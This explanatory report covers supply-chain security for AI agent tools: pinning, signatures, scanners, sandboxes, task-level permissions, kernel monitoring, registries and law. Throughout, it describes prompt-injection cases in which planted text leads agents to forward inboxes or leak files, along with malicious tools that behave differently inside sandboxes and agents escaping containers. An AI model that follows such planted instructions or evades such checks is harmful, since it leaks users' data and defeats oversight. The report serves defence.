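where t is a threshold. At a threshold of 145, this blocked all three malicious updates but also 22 of 40 legitimate ones. At 233, it accepted all the legitimate updates but blocked only one of the malicious ones. No threshold separated the two groups, which is unsurprising when a single added line was enough to turn postmark-mcp into a means of theft.

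A lock file extends version pinning to a server's dependencies. Corelight pinned each of five servers to one version of its source, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, and turned off update checks. It also started the servers directly, because a launcher might ignore the lock file. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the original list.

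On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched, and some of the 40 were important for security. Locking can also preserve a malicious release: if an organisation creates its lock file during the few hours when one is online, it will keep installing that release until someone notices.

Someone therefore has to maintain the lock. Every night, Lagermann checks the servers he looks after for known vulnerabilities, and he updates any affected server the next morning. This is a lot of work for a small organisation. In Corelight's example, a single server had at least 23 package changes in five weeks, so someone would have to review four or five a week, although automated checks could handle many of them.

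If a skill links to a page, the reviewer can save a copy during the review and change the skill to use it. AIR's later replacement of the page would then have had no effect. The reviewer also has to follow links within the page, because saved instructions may still tell the agent to install the newest version of a package. The skill's stated reason for using live documentation, that the software was new and still changing, was plausible. Saved instructions for such software may soon stop working, and some content, such as exchange rates, is useless unless current.

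### What a signature adds

A hash shows that something changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues address this with ETDI, a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol in which the publisher signs each tool's definition with a private key and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The definition includes the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions.

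The client then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. It asks for approval again if the version number is higher, or if the number is the same but the content has a different hash. If the number is lower, the client allows the tool, warns about it or blocks it, depending on the organisation's policy. Someone who breaks into the server but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid new definition.

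The weakness is that the signature covers a tool's definition but not its running code. Bhatt and colleagues propose including a hash of the server's interface, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives, so that changing the interface would require a new version. But their imaginary wallpaper tool could start uploading documents without any change to its interface. ETDI requires the provider to issue a new definition when a tool's functions change, but a dishonest provider would not do so.

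Signing the code as well would close part of this gap for tools that run on the user's machine. But Kan and colleagues note that an update with a valid signature from its maintainer can still be malicious. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other. Signatures are most useful against stolen accounts and altered downloads, provided the attacker doesn't also get the signing key and the user has the right publisher's key.

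### Deciding whether to accept an update

Once a control holds back a change, someone has to decide whether to allow it. Bishop Fox, a security company, recommends that organisations keep an internal registry of pinned tools and review each tool again before updating its pin. The review can cover any of the four kinds of change if the organisation has copies of the old and new content.

Comparing the versions is a good start, because the reviewer has to read only the differences. A person could easily have noticed the line in postmark-mcp that copied emails. OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering*, guidance from a software security non-profit, also advises looking for changes to schemas and settings, newly installed dependencies, and connections to unknown addresses. Comparison takes much longer for a large update, and it reveals little if the publisher has compiled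 the code or obfuscated it (made it deliberately hard to read).

A second scan is cheaper, but it has the same weaknesses as the first. Kan and colleagues ran several scanners on malicious and legitimate updates, in both readable and obfuscated form. Companies also obfuscate code to protect legitimate products. The table shows how many updates each scanner rejected.

| Scanner | Malicious, readable | Malicious, obfuscated | Legitimate, readable | Legitimate, obfuscated |
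|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner with a language model | 98.3% | 6.7% | 0 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| SkillFortify | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In this small test, SkillFortify and SkillSpector each gave the same verdict on malicious and legitimate updates of the same form. Cisco's scanner worked well on readable code but was almost useless on obfuscated code. An organisation could reasonably require readable updates, or refuse an update whose code suddenly becomes unreadable. That would exclude some honest publishers, but it would keep updates in the form that Cisco's scanner handled well.

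Running the update in a sandbox did not require readable code. Kan and colleagues' system raised an alarm in all 30 tests of malicious versions and in none of the 30 tests of harmless ones. But a malicious version they built to behave differently outside the sandbox passed all five sandbox tests and caused harm in all five ordinary runs.

Sandbox tests of long documents took an average of 113 seconds and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for an earlier scan of the code. The cost is trivial for a company with a few dozen tools, although Kan and colleagues consider it a serious limitation. For such a company, the conditions that the test doesn't cover are a much greater concern. The time is a bigger problem for a registry with over a million skills.

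The organisation can also ask users for consent again, as ETDI does. Like a scanner's warning, the request helps only if it describes something specific. A notice that version 1.0.16 is available gives users nothing to judge. People may also get used to approving frequent requests without reading them. A company can reduce this problem by having one reviewer decide for all its users and asking the users only when a tool needs new permissions.

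Waiting a few days before installing ordinary updates gives other people time to find malicious ones. A one-day delay would have avoided both PyPI packages in the Paperclip attack, but even two weeks would not have been long enough to avoid the skills. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so fixes for serious vulnerabilities should get an immediate review, while new features can wait.

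### Recalling a malicious tool

Even after all these checks, an organisation may learn that it has installed a malicious tool. Removing the tool from a registry prevents new installations from there but doesn't delete existing copies. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, which warned that copies might remain on users' machines, in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. According to TechRadar, people who had installed the skills would have to remove them by hand.

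Removal can also be incomplete at the source. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm, but that did not affect copies already in use. According to Hoppe, AIR's demonstration skill was still in a public GitHub repository in September 2026, three months after the company published its report.

Pinning can make a recall harder because it preserves a malicious version as reliably as a safe one, and an internal registry may go on supplying its own copy after the public one is gone. But if the organisation has recorded which version and hash it installed on each machine, it can search those records for the machines that have the malicious version. It can also block that hash everywhere, including in copies with a different name. Without such a record, The Hacker News notes, the first job is to find out which skills are already running.

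Deleting the tool doesn't undo what it has already done, and a thief can keep using any keys it copied. Zenity Labs advises organisations to search their network records for connections to the attacker's addresses, and to treat both the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious program ran. If they can't rule out that it ran, they should replace every credential it could have reached. The program's target list contained more than 100 file locations, including keys for cloud services, code repositories and databases.

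## Limiting what an approved tool can do

Some malicious tools will pass every check. In the earlier example of a registry with 100,000 tools, 160 of them malicious, a scanner followed by a sandbox let through about 108 of the malicious tools. A company that picked 40 of the remaining tools at random would have about a 4% chance of installing at least one malicious tool. The real chance could be higher, because attackers work to make their tools popular. So the company also has to decide how much damage an approved tool could do.

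Limits on an approved tool can restrict the tool's own program, which helps when the harm is in the code. They can also restrict which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, which helps when the harm is in text that the agent reads.

### What each limit stops

A calculator that runs in a container with no private files can't read the user's passwords or encrypt the user's documents. The company can also cap the container's processor time and memory, which limits a tool that tries to slow the machine down. However, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* notes that capable agents can escape containers through misconfiguration, excessive privileges, or flaws in the container software or operating system. Even a fully isolated calculator sends its results back to the agent, and those results can include an instruction to use another tool to email a private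 file.

A narrow credential gives access only to what the tool needs, such as one code repository instead of all. A thief who copies it gains less, although the tool can still misuse the access it has. A list of allowed network addresses stops a tool from sending data to an unlisted server or fetching a program from one. A calculator needs no addresses, and a currency converter may need only one. The list is weaker if it includes a service where anyone can open an account, such as a file-sharing site, because an attacker can open one and collect the data there.

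Mail tools are harder to limit. The postmark-mcp package sent its developer a hidden copy of every email, using the same mail service as the email itself. A container, a send-only credential, and a network allowlist containing only the mail service would all have let the copy through. To stop it, the company needs a check after the tool's code has run, for example at its own mail server, where it can compare the actual recipients with the ones the user requested.

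Human approval works best for actions that can't be undone, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But the approver sees the request that goes into the tool, not what the tool does with it. In the postmark-mcp case, that request named only the intended recipient.

| Limit | Harm it can stop | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Container without private files | Reading, deleting or encrypting the user's files | Misuse of data the agent passes to the tool; misleading results |
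| Narrow credential | Access to other accounts and repositories | Misuse of the access it grants |
| List of allowed addresses | Contact with unknown servers | Leaks through an allowed service |
| Per-task permissions | Calls the task doesn't need | Harm inside an allowed call |
| Human approval | Irreversible acts that the person recognises as wrong | Acts that look correct or that the tool's code hides |

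The company can't put a remote MCP server's code in a container, so it can limit only what the agent sends to the server and which accounts the user connects.

### Permissions for a single task

An agent may need to send email for one task but not for the next, so a fixed set of permissions is often too broad. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that writes rules for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. A program between the agent and its tools checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. The program can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so the agent can try something else.

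In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. From this request, a language model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails, and the agent then posts the summary.

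Planted text might also fool the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or under a rule that the company has set in advance.

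Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data that tools return. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents remained useful for ordinary tasks. The approver accepted every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

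*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses the second objection only if someone rejects the updates that should not be allowed. In the AgentDojo experiments, 6% of updates needed approval, which may be few enough for a person to review carefully.

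Progent has a larger gap when the tool itself is malicious, a case these tests did not cover. It checks a call before the tool runs. If the policy allows an email to Alice, Progent passes the call to postmark-mcp, whose code can then add the hidden recipient. A company would therefore need to use Progent alongside limits on what the tool's code can do. Shi, He and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product, and attacks that change only the agent's written answer.

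### Harmless tools that leak data together

Approving tools one by one misses harm that comes from combining them. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that uses only non-malicious tools. One tool fetches outside text, such as a web page, another reads private data, and a third sends data out. If an attacker has planted instructions in the page, the agent may follow them, read a private file and send it to the attacker. Each tool works as described, so a scanner would correctly pass all of them.

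The team collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model and human reviewers picked out 5,666 that might be usable in such an attack. The team then ran these in a real client, checked the logs, and confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%) were usable. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data, 190 could send data out, and only two could do all three.

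There are 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, ways to choose one tool for each job. A registry's reviewers can't check every combination, and they don't know which tools a user will install together. A company with 20 tools can at least check whether its own set covers all three jobs.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues tested how often the attack works by building ten chains from popular tools and running each one ten times in the code editor Cursor, set to run tools without asking. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The most reliable chain worked in eight of its ten runs. The one that never worked combined tools for reading web pages, planning projects and cataloguing music. The team thinks it failed because it was hard to make the agent see these as parts of one task.

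Leak rates varied widely by model. In tests of one chain across five clients, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in 75 runs each. Their true leak rates could still be as high as about 4%, and an attacker could write new text aimed at those models. The client also mattered, as nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks happened in Codex.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues don't regard user confirmation as a reliable defence, partly because some clients let the agent act without it. A company could instead avoid giving one session all three abilities (reading outside text, accessing private files and sending messages). An agent that reads web pages could run without access to private files, or it could lose permission to send messages once it has read outside text. Progent can have a similar effect by limiting the agent to the tools a request needs. For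 example, a request to summarise a web page needs only the tool that fetches it.

A malicious tool makes such chains easier to exploit because it can supply the planted text itself whenever the agent calls it. Running that tool in a container doesn't help, since the other tools read and send the data.

### Monitoring tools in use

Every limit still allows some harm, so a company also needs a way to notice it. The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles the same system calls that a sandbox records. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues tested whether kernel records reveal attacks that an agent's own records miss.

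The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, each with one task in a new container. Monitoring software logged 15 kinds of kernel event, with an average of about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the list of tools and the agent's transcript. Attacks came through altered versions of 31 real MCP servers, and through files, web pages, stored memory, retrieved documents and the user's own prompts. The researchers counted a session as malicious only if the records showed that the attack had taken effect.

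Ten detectors, ranging from decision-tree methods to language models, scored each session using the agent's records, the kernel records or both. The team measured how often a detector scored a random malicious session above a random session from the rest, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten detectors did best with both kinds of record when the test attacks resembled those in training. When the team kept a whole family of attacks out of training, seven of the ten did best with both. In that harder test, the decision-tree method XGBoost scored 0.750 with kernel records alone and 0.850 with both.

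Different attacks leave evidence in different places. These scores are averages over the ten detectors, from the easier test:

| Attack | Agent's records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Instructions planted in a retrieved document | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The secret copying never appears in the transcript, while the planted instructions change what the agent writes without causing unusual activity on the machine.

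A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the team trained for this purpose scored highest on the harder test, at 0.922, using only kernel records. But those records listed the network addresses each session contacted and the names of its temporary files. When the team masked most of these and retrained the model, the score fell to 0.759. The simulated thefts used addresses reserved for documentation and testing, which a real thief would not use, so the higher score may be too optimistic.

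The team also tested four of the detectors on 592 sessions with a different agent and model. Three scored above 0.84, but the fourth, TabPFN, fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files in use, which is never zero with Claude Code but was often zero with the other agent. A company should therefore test a monitor on the agents it runs.

### A scanner and a rule engine on the same sessions

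King, Zhang and colleagues also compared four of their detectors with Cisco's MCP Scanner on 1,871 sessions that involved MCP servers, 731 of them malicious. The scanner checked only the tool lists, using pattern rules.

| Detector | Malicious sessions caught | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with labelled examples | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | 91.7% | 4.0% |
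| XGBoost | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kernel records only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner flagged malicious sessions slightly less often than other sessions, so its warnings were no better than chance. Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 changed only how the server behaved and left its tool list unchanged, so no scan of the list could have found them. Many of the other alterations reworded the phrases that the scanner's rules match.

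However, the comparison puts the scanner at a disadvantage. The "other" sessions include some in which a malicious server's attack did not take effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description that the agent then ignored, the study counted a correct warning as a false alarm, so the 16.3% is not a false alarm rate for harmless tools. The detectors also had the record of a finished session, and most of them had been trained on the same kinds of attacks.

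Falco, a widely used open-source program that applies rules to kernel events, failed in the opposite way. When the team ran the Falco rules that suited their records on the full collection, every session broke at least one, so Falco flagged all the harmless sessions along with the attacks. Its default rules are meant for servers, where a new command shell or a hidden temporary file is unusual, but Claude Code creates both in ordinary work. Ranking sessions by the number of rules they broke gave a score of only 0.565.

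Even a good monitor would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, only about 4% of the Llama detector's warnings would be correct. The detectors also analyze completed sessions, so they can flag a theft only after it has happened. A company can still use a warning to work out which credentials to replace, but a network limit might have prevented the theft. The company also can't collect kernel records from a machine that runs a remote server.

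### Where existing products offer little protection

*MCP-DPT* assigns each of 49 attacks to the part of an MCP system best placed to stop it. It then assesses which of the attacks each of 13 existing defences could address, based on the defences' design rather than on tests. For each part, the table gives the highest share of attacks that any single product covers.

| Part of the system | Highest coverage | Product |
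|---|---|---|
| Language model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
| Host (the application that runs the agent) | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client software | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP |
| MCP server | 50% | MCP-Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |

The low coverage at the host is a serious problem because the host turns the model's decisions into tool calls and could enforce limits on all of them. The host is also the fallback when a registry approves a tool that later becomes malicious. The network connection has even less protection, since ten of the 13 products cover none of the attacks there.

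The percentages are rough, and some contradict other parts of the paper. The abstract describes the supply chain as a persistent gap, but the summary table lists ToolHive as covering every supply-chain attack, and a more detailed table lists it as covering none. The finding about the host is more dependable, because every product covers less than half of the host attacks in both tables.

### The cost of tight limits

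Limits can be loose enough to allow harmful actions or tight enough to stop a tool from doing its job. If Progent had refused all wider permissions in the to-do list example, it would have blocked the summary along with the planted instruction. If it had allowed every tool that any task might need, the agent could have forwarded the inbox. It is encouraging that only 6% of updates needed approval, but that figure comes from simulated tasks, and real work may require more exceptions.

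Monitoring involves a similar choice between catching more malicious sessions and raising fewer false alarms. The Llama detector caught 82.2% of malicious sessions when limited to flagging at most 1% of harmless ones, and 99.3% when the limit was 5%. A company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would get up to 10 false alarms a day at the 1% limit and up to 50 at the 5% limit.

The company also has to work out which files and addresses each tool needs. It can start from the record of a sandbox test run before approval, allowing what the tool used there and blocking everything else. Functions that the test never reached will then fail the first time someone needs them. Staff who have to wait days for an exception may ask for blanket access instead, so somebody has to handle requests for exceptions quickly.

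Limiting access interferes least with tools that need little of it. A calculator works just as well without a network connection or access to private files, so a company has no reason to allow either. With a mail tool, the company could let the agent write freely to colleagues but require the user to confirm new outside addresses. The mail server should enforce that rule, because the tool's code could otherwise add a recipient after the user has confirmed the message.

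## Choosing a registry and approving a tool

A company can choose which registries its tools come from, though it has little influence over how well a registry's scanner works. It can choose from four kinds of source, which differ mainly in who has examined a tool before the company does.

| Source | Who checks what | What a listing or pass means | Cost in choice and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open index (mcp.so, skillsmp.com, the official MCP Registry) | Usually nobody checks the tool itself. The official registry checks who controls the account or domain behind a server's name. | The tool exists. In the official registry, the name also belongs to the publisher. | Almost none |
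| Scanned marketplace (ClawHub, Skills.sh) | Automated scanners check the files. People mostly step in after a report. | The scanners found nothing serious in that version. | A short wait for the scan |
| Curated collection (Docker's catalogue, OpenAI's directory, Anthropic's verified connectors) | The operator checks that the tool works and follows its rules. Docker also reviews code. | The tool met the operator's rules at the time of review. | Far fewer tools, and reviews of unpredictable length |
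| An organisation's private list | The organisation's own staff check whatever they choose to. | The organisation accepts the tool for its own use. | Every tool and update waits for staff |

The loss of choice can be large. Docker lists a little over 300 MCP servers. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 in Anthropic's directory on 19 June; Anthropic calls them connectors. The security company UpGuard puts GitHub's registry at about 57. The official MCP Registry had 18,770 active servers by one count. A few hundred may be enough for common jobs such as sending mail, but someone who needs to connect to an obscure accounting program will probably have to look elsewhere.

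### What the directories check

The official registry mainly supplies data to other registries. In *The MCP Registry*, Model Context Protocol advises against agent programs using the registry directly, and expects marketplaces to copy its entries and add their own ratings or security checks. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, so a server can stay listed after someone reports a flaw in it.

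Anthropic scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. It then selects some connectors that seem especially useful, and reviewers test every tool in them before labeling them Verified. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". A Trojan mail tool could pass a functional test because it does send mail. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as any other connector's.

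Anthropic's written rules cover more than its tests do. Its policy for software in its directories requires a tool's description to precisely match what the tool does, and bans tools that contain hidden instructions or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. The ban on fetching instructions would probably exclude AIR's web design skill, which sent agents to a page that AIR later replaced. It gives Anthropic grounds to remove such a tool, but someone has to notice the breach first.

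OpenAI asks more of publishers. Its directory lists plugins, which contain skills, an MCP server or both. Developers must verify their personal or business identity and prove that they control the server's domain by placing a token there. They also supply a test account, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. These tests have the same weakness as Anthropic's, because the developer of a Trojan would write the tests for it.

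After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day. It holds back new tools and changed descriptions until they have completed and passed automated checks, and keeps the old description in use until then. These rules would have delayed the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration, at least until a scanner had checked it. But OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says the company keeps only the tool's definition, not the server's code, and that changes to the server take effect before any scan can find them. A remote mail server could still start copying messages to its owner after approval.

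Docker examines code most closely, at least for servers that run on the user's machine. It builds these itself from a specific commit, a fixed version of the source code, and signs the result. Every night it checks for newer commits and proposes updates for the servers that have them. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then review the changes. When Docker (2025) introduced this process, critical findings blocked an update, while high or medium findings only produced a warning. People still read the reports at that point, but Docker planned to eventually approve most updates automatically. A company that relies on the catalogue should find out whether it now does.

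The reviewing agents read code from strangers, so instructions planted in it could mislead them. Docker runs the agents without secrets or direct internet access, and they can't change the code. These limits keep a misled agent from leaking anything, but it can still report that a malicious update is safe. By December 2025 the reviews had found honest mistakes with security consequences but no malicious code, so it's still unclear how many malicious updates they would catch. When a server is remote, Docker has no program to build.

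### Keeping a private list

A private list can draw on any of these sources. Docker lets a company pick servers from its catalogue, add private ones and control which versions staff use. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, members can connect to a listed server only after an owner or an authorised colleague has added it for the organisation. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of control over who can introduce or update a skill.

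The list helps only if the software on employees' machines enforces it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a "Registry only" setting, which allows only servers from the company's registry to run. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says the setting matches servers by their ID and cannot yet strictly prevent users from installing others. GitHub also offers allowlists based on a server's address, which users can't override locally. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) warns companies not to treat a server's name as a security control, because users can rename servers. If a rule is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, the server stays blocked.

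A company could have a strict list of MCP servers while its staff install Copilot plugins from anywhere. *Where GitHub Copilot extension points break governance*, by the consultancy Xebia, found no setting that restricts which plugin marketplaces an employee can add to Copilot's command-line program, and no central record of which plugins employees had installed.

Windows enforces some rules in the operating system. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out a plan to require a unique identity and signed code for every server, so that Microsoft can check where a server came from and revoke it. Windows now has an on-device registry where agents find the machine's servers, and administrators can log what passes between agents and servers. A directly installed server without a package identity doesn't appear in that registry unless the user turns on a setting that Microsoft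 labels as reducing protections.

### What an identity check proves

On ClawHub, the part of a plugin's name before the slash, called its scope, is supposed to identify the publisher. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the scopes @openclaw and @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts, a practice known as scope squatting. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the registry's 1,508 plugins had a scope. ClawHub's documentation already stated that the scope should match the owner, but the registry did not enforce this consistently. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the gap was among packages already published.

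All 23 plugins could run code inside the agent's environment, and some could make payments or export the agent's settings. According to HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*, they belonged to 15 accounts, and ClawHub's scanner had passed 17 of them as clean, including one called security-gate. The scanner may have been right, because Manifold found no malicious code in any of the 23, but a scan for malicious code doesn't detect misleading names. A malicious update would have reached people who thought they had installed an official tool. ClawHub unlisted all 23 within two days of Manifold's report and added a process for disputing names.

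Even a properly enforced scope doesn't prove that the company it names owns it. On npm, the first person to register a scope gets it, and SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* notes that nobody checks trademarks. An attacker can therefore register a plausible version of a company's name before the company does. Users of the official MCP Registry also have to know which account or domain is the right one.

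The check can also fail. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a flaw in the official registry's software that let publishers list a container image without proving they owned it when the registry couldn't complete its check. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw, which ReleaseAlert lists as low severity. GitHub's allowlists avoid this kind of mistake by blocking anything they can't verify.

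OpenAI's identity check is stronger because it connects a plugin to a named person or business. This makes it harder for a banned publisher to return and gives victims someone to pursue. Anthropic requires developers to verify that they control the addresses their software uses, but its directory doesn't ask for technical proof that they own the domain.

None of these checks shows that a publisher is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have proved control of their own account and still copied every email. Identity checks mainly protect against impersonation, and users can get much of the same protection by following the link to the tool from the company's official website.

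### What missed detections require of registries

Since every scanner misses some malicious tools, users need to know how reliable a pass is. A registry should at least publish the scanner's version, model and settings with each verdict. ClawHub publishes some of these details. For example, its audit page *Openclaw Plugin* (2026) gives a verdict of "suspicious" with medium confidence, names GPT-5 mini as the model and shows when the scan took place.

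Error rates are much harder to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker describe their reviews without giving a miss rate or a false alarm rate. OpenClaw comes closer by publishing dated results on a public test set. Registries have a commercial reason to withhold these rates, because one that admits to missing 20% of malicious tools looks worse than one that publishes nothing. Large customers could change this by asking for the figures before they sign a contract.

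Rechecking tools after listing is more common. OpenAI scans servers daily, ClawHub introduced daily rescans in February 2026, and Docker reviews new versions as its nightly search finds them. Anthropic's policy provides for ongoing reviews without specifying how often.

Registries are least helpful to people who have already installed a malicious tool. When maintainers remove a server from the official registry, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave the description available. Other marketplaces may then remove the server from their own lists. Model Context Protocol suggests that marketplaces fetch new data about once an hour, so a removal could spread quickly, but a marketplace that ignores the deleted mark would keep offering the server.

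The removal policies of the official registry, Anthropic and OpenAI cover a tool's listing but don't promise to notify people who have already used the tool. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to notify them because people connect tools through an account. An open index often can't, since it only links to a download on another site, but it could publish a dated list of removed tools with their hashes for companies to check against their own records. A direct notice should also list the affected versions and the credentials that users need to replace.

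### Legal duties and official advice

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the main EU law on malicious or vulnerable software products. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties start, manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, document their components and take due care with components made by others. A company that sells an agent with third-party tools built in would therefore have to vet those tools. The Act doesn't put this duty on a company that only uses an agent.

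Reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and inform affected users. An incident that leads to malicious code in a product can count as severe. If an attacker took over a commercial mail tool, its developer would have to report this, but the rule helps less when the developer is the attacker.

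Many agent tools and registries probably fall outside the Act, which largely exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret it, add that merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. A registry that supplies tools commercially may have duties as a distributor, but the Act has no general requirement for registries to scan listings or publish error rates. Separately, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a contract with a remote server's operator if that operator processes personal data on the company's behalf.

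Most other official material is advice. In its guidance on supply-chain risk (SP 800-161), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends assessing suppliers, recording where components come from and inspecting them for tampering. Private companies can choose whether to follow it. Under the UK government's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, developed with the National Cyber Security Centre, software vendors should assess the risks of third-party components. The guidance from OWASP and the NSA, which deals more directly with agent tools, is also voluntary. A contract can still make such advice binding, for example if a customer requires its suppliers to follow NIST's guidance.

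### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a property-management firm wants its agent to email tenants about repairs. An employee suggests Quillpost, a fictional MCP server that passes messages to a company's own mail server.

The firm's reviewer finds two listings. The one with more installs is on an open marketplace, under an account with no visible connection to Quillpost's developer. The other is in the official registry under the developer's domain, and the developer's website links to the same source code. The reviewer chooses the second listing because these connections rule out a simple imitation. However, nobody at the firm has heard of the developer, and controlling a domain doesn't show that the developer is honest. The developer also offers a remote version, but the firm prefers the local one because it can inspect the code and keep tenants' data on its own machines.

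The server's three tools send a message, check an address and list recent messages. A scanner flags one tool's description because it tells the agent to check the address before sending. The reviewer judges this an ordinary instruction and records the reason. The other descriptions contain no instructions about unrelated tools or private files.

The reviewer then downloads version 2.3.1, records its hash and confirms that the installed files match the public source. The code passes the list of recipients from the agent's call to the mail server without adding anyone. But the program also sends error reports to the developer, and these can include the text of a failed message. The documentation doesn't mention this. When the firm asks, the developer replies that the reports help with debugging and explains how to turn them off. The explanation is plausible, but a dishonest developer could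 give the same one. The firm turns the reports off and decides to block the connection as well, so it doesn't have to determine the developer's motive.

Next, the reviewer runs Quillpost in a sandbox with decoy files, fake passwords and a test mail server that records every recipient. The agent sends 200 messages, including invoices and password resets, with the clock set to various dates over two months. All of them reach only the requested recipients, and Quillpost never opens the decoy files. If Quillpost misdirected more than about 1.5% of messages like these, the test would probably have caught it. The test could still miss a trigger the reviewer didn't think of, such as a particular recipient's name.

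The firm can make a rough estimate of the remaining doubt. The odds that a tool is malicious are the ratio of malicious to harmless tools among those like it. If a test has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, a pass multiplies the odds by m / (1 − f). With one scan and one sandbox test whose errors are independent,

odds after both passes = odds before × [m₁ / (1 − f₁)] × [m₂ / (1 − f₂)].

If the firm's scan misses 63% of malicious tools, as Cisco's MCP Scanner did with Trojans, and its sandbox test misses 12%, as SkillDetonate did with real malicious skills, passing both tests lowers the odds that Quillpost is malicious about 13-fold. This assumes that both tests rarely raise false alarms. The chance that Quillpost is malicious would then be about 1 in 8,000 if it came from a source where 0.16% of tools are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' census. It would be about 1 in 100 if the share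 were 11.9%, as in Koi's first audit of ClawHub, so the difference between the two sources affects the odds more than both tests combined.

These figures are rough, because the error rates come from other kinds of tool and the firm doesn't know how often small developers' mail servers are malicious. Even at 1 in 8,000, giving Quillpost access it doesn't need would be careless.

The firm approves version 2.3.1, with its dependencies locked, for the eight employees who handle repairs. Quillpost runs in a container without private files and can contact only the firm's mail server. Its credential lets it send mail but not read it, so the firm disables the tool that lists recent messages. The mail server automatically delivers messages to tenants and contractors already in the firm's address book, and holds messages to anyone else until an employee confirms them. It also compares the actual recipients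 with those in the agent's request, since an extra recipient could also be in the address book.

These limits leave one serious risk. Quillpost could alter the wording of a message sent to the right tenant, for instance by replacing the bank account for a payment. The firm can't reliably detect this by comparing texts because Quillpost also changes the formatting. The firm therefore sets the mail server to reject any message from Quillpost that contains payment details, and staff send those messages themselves.

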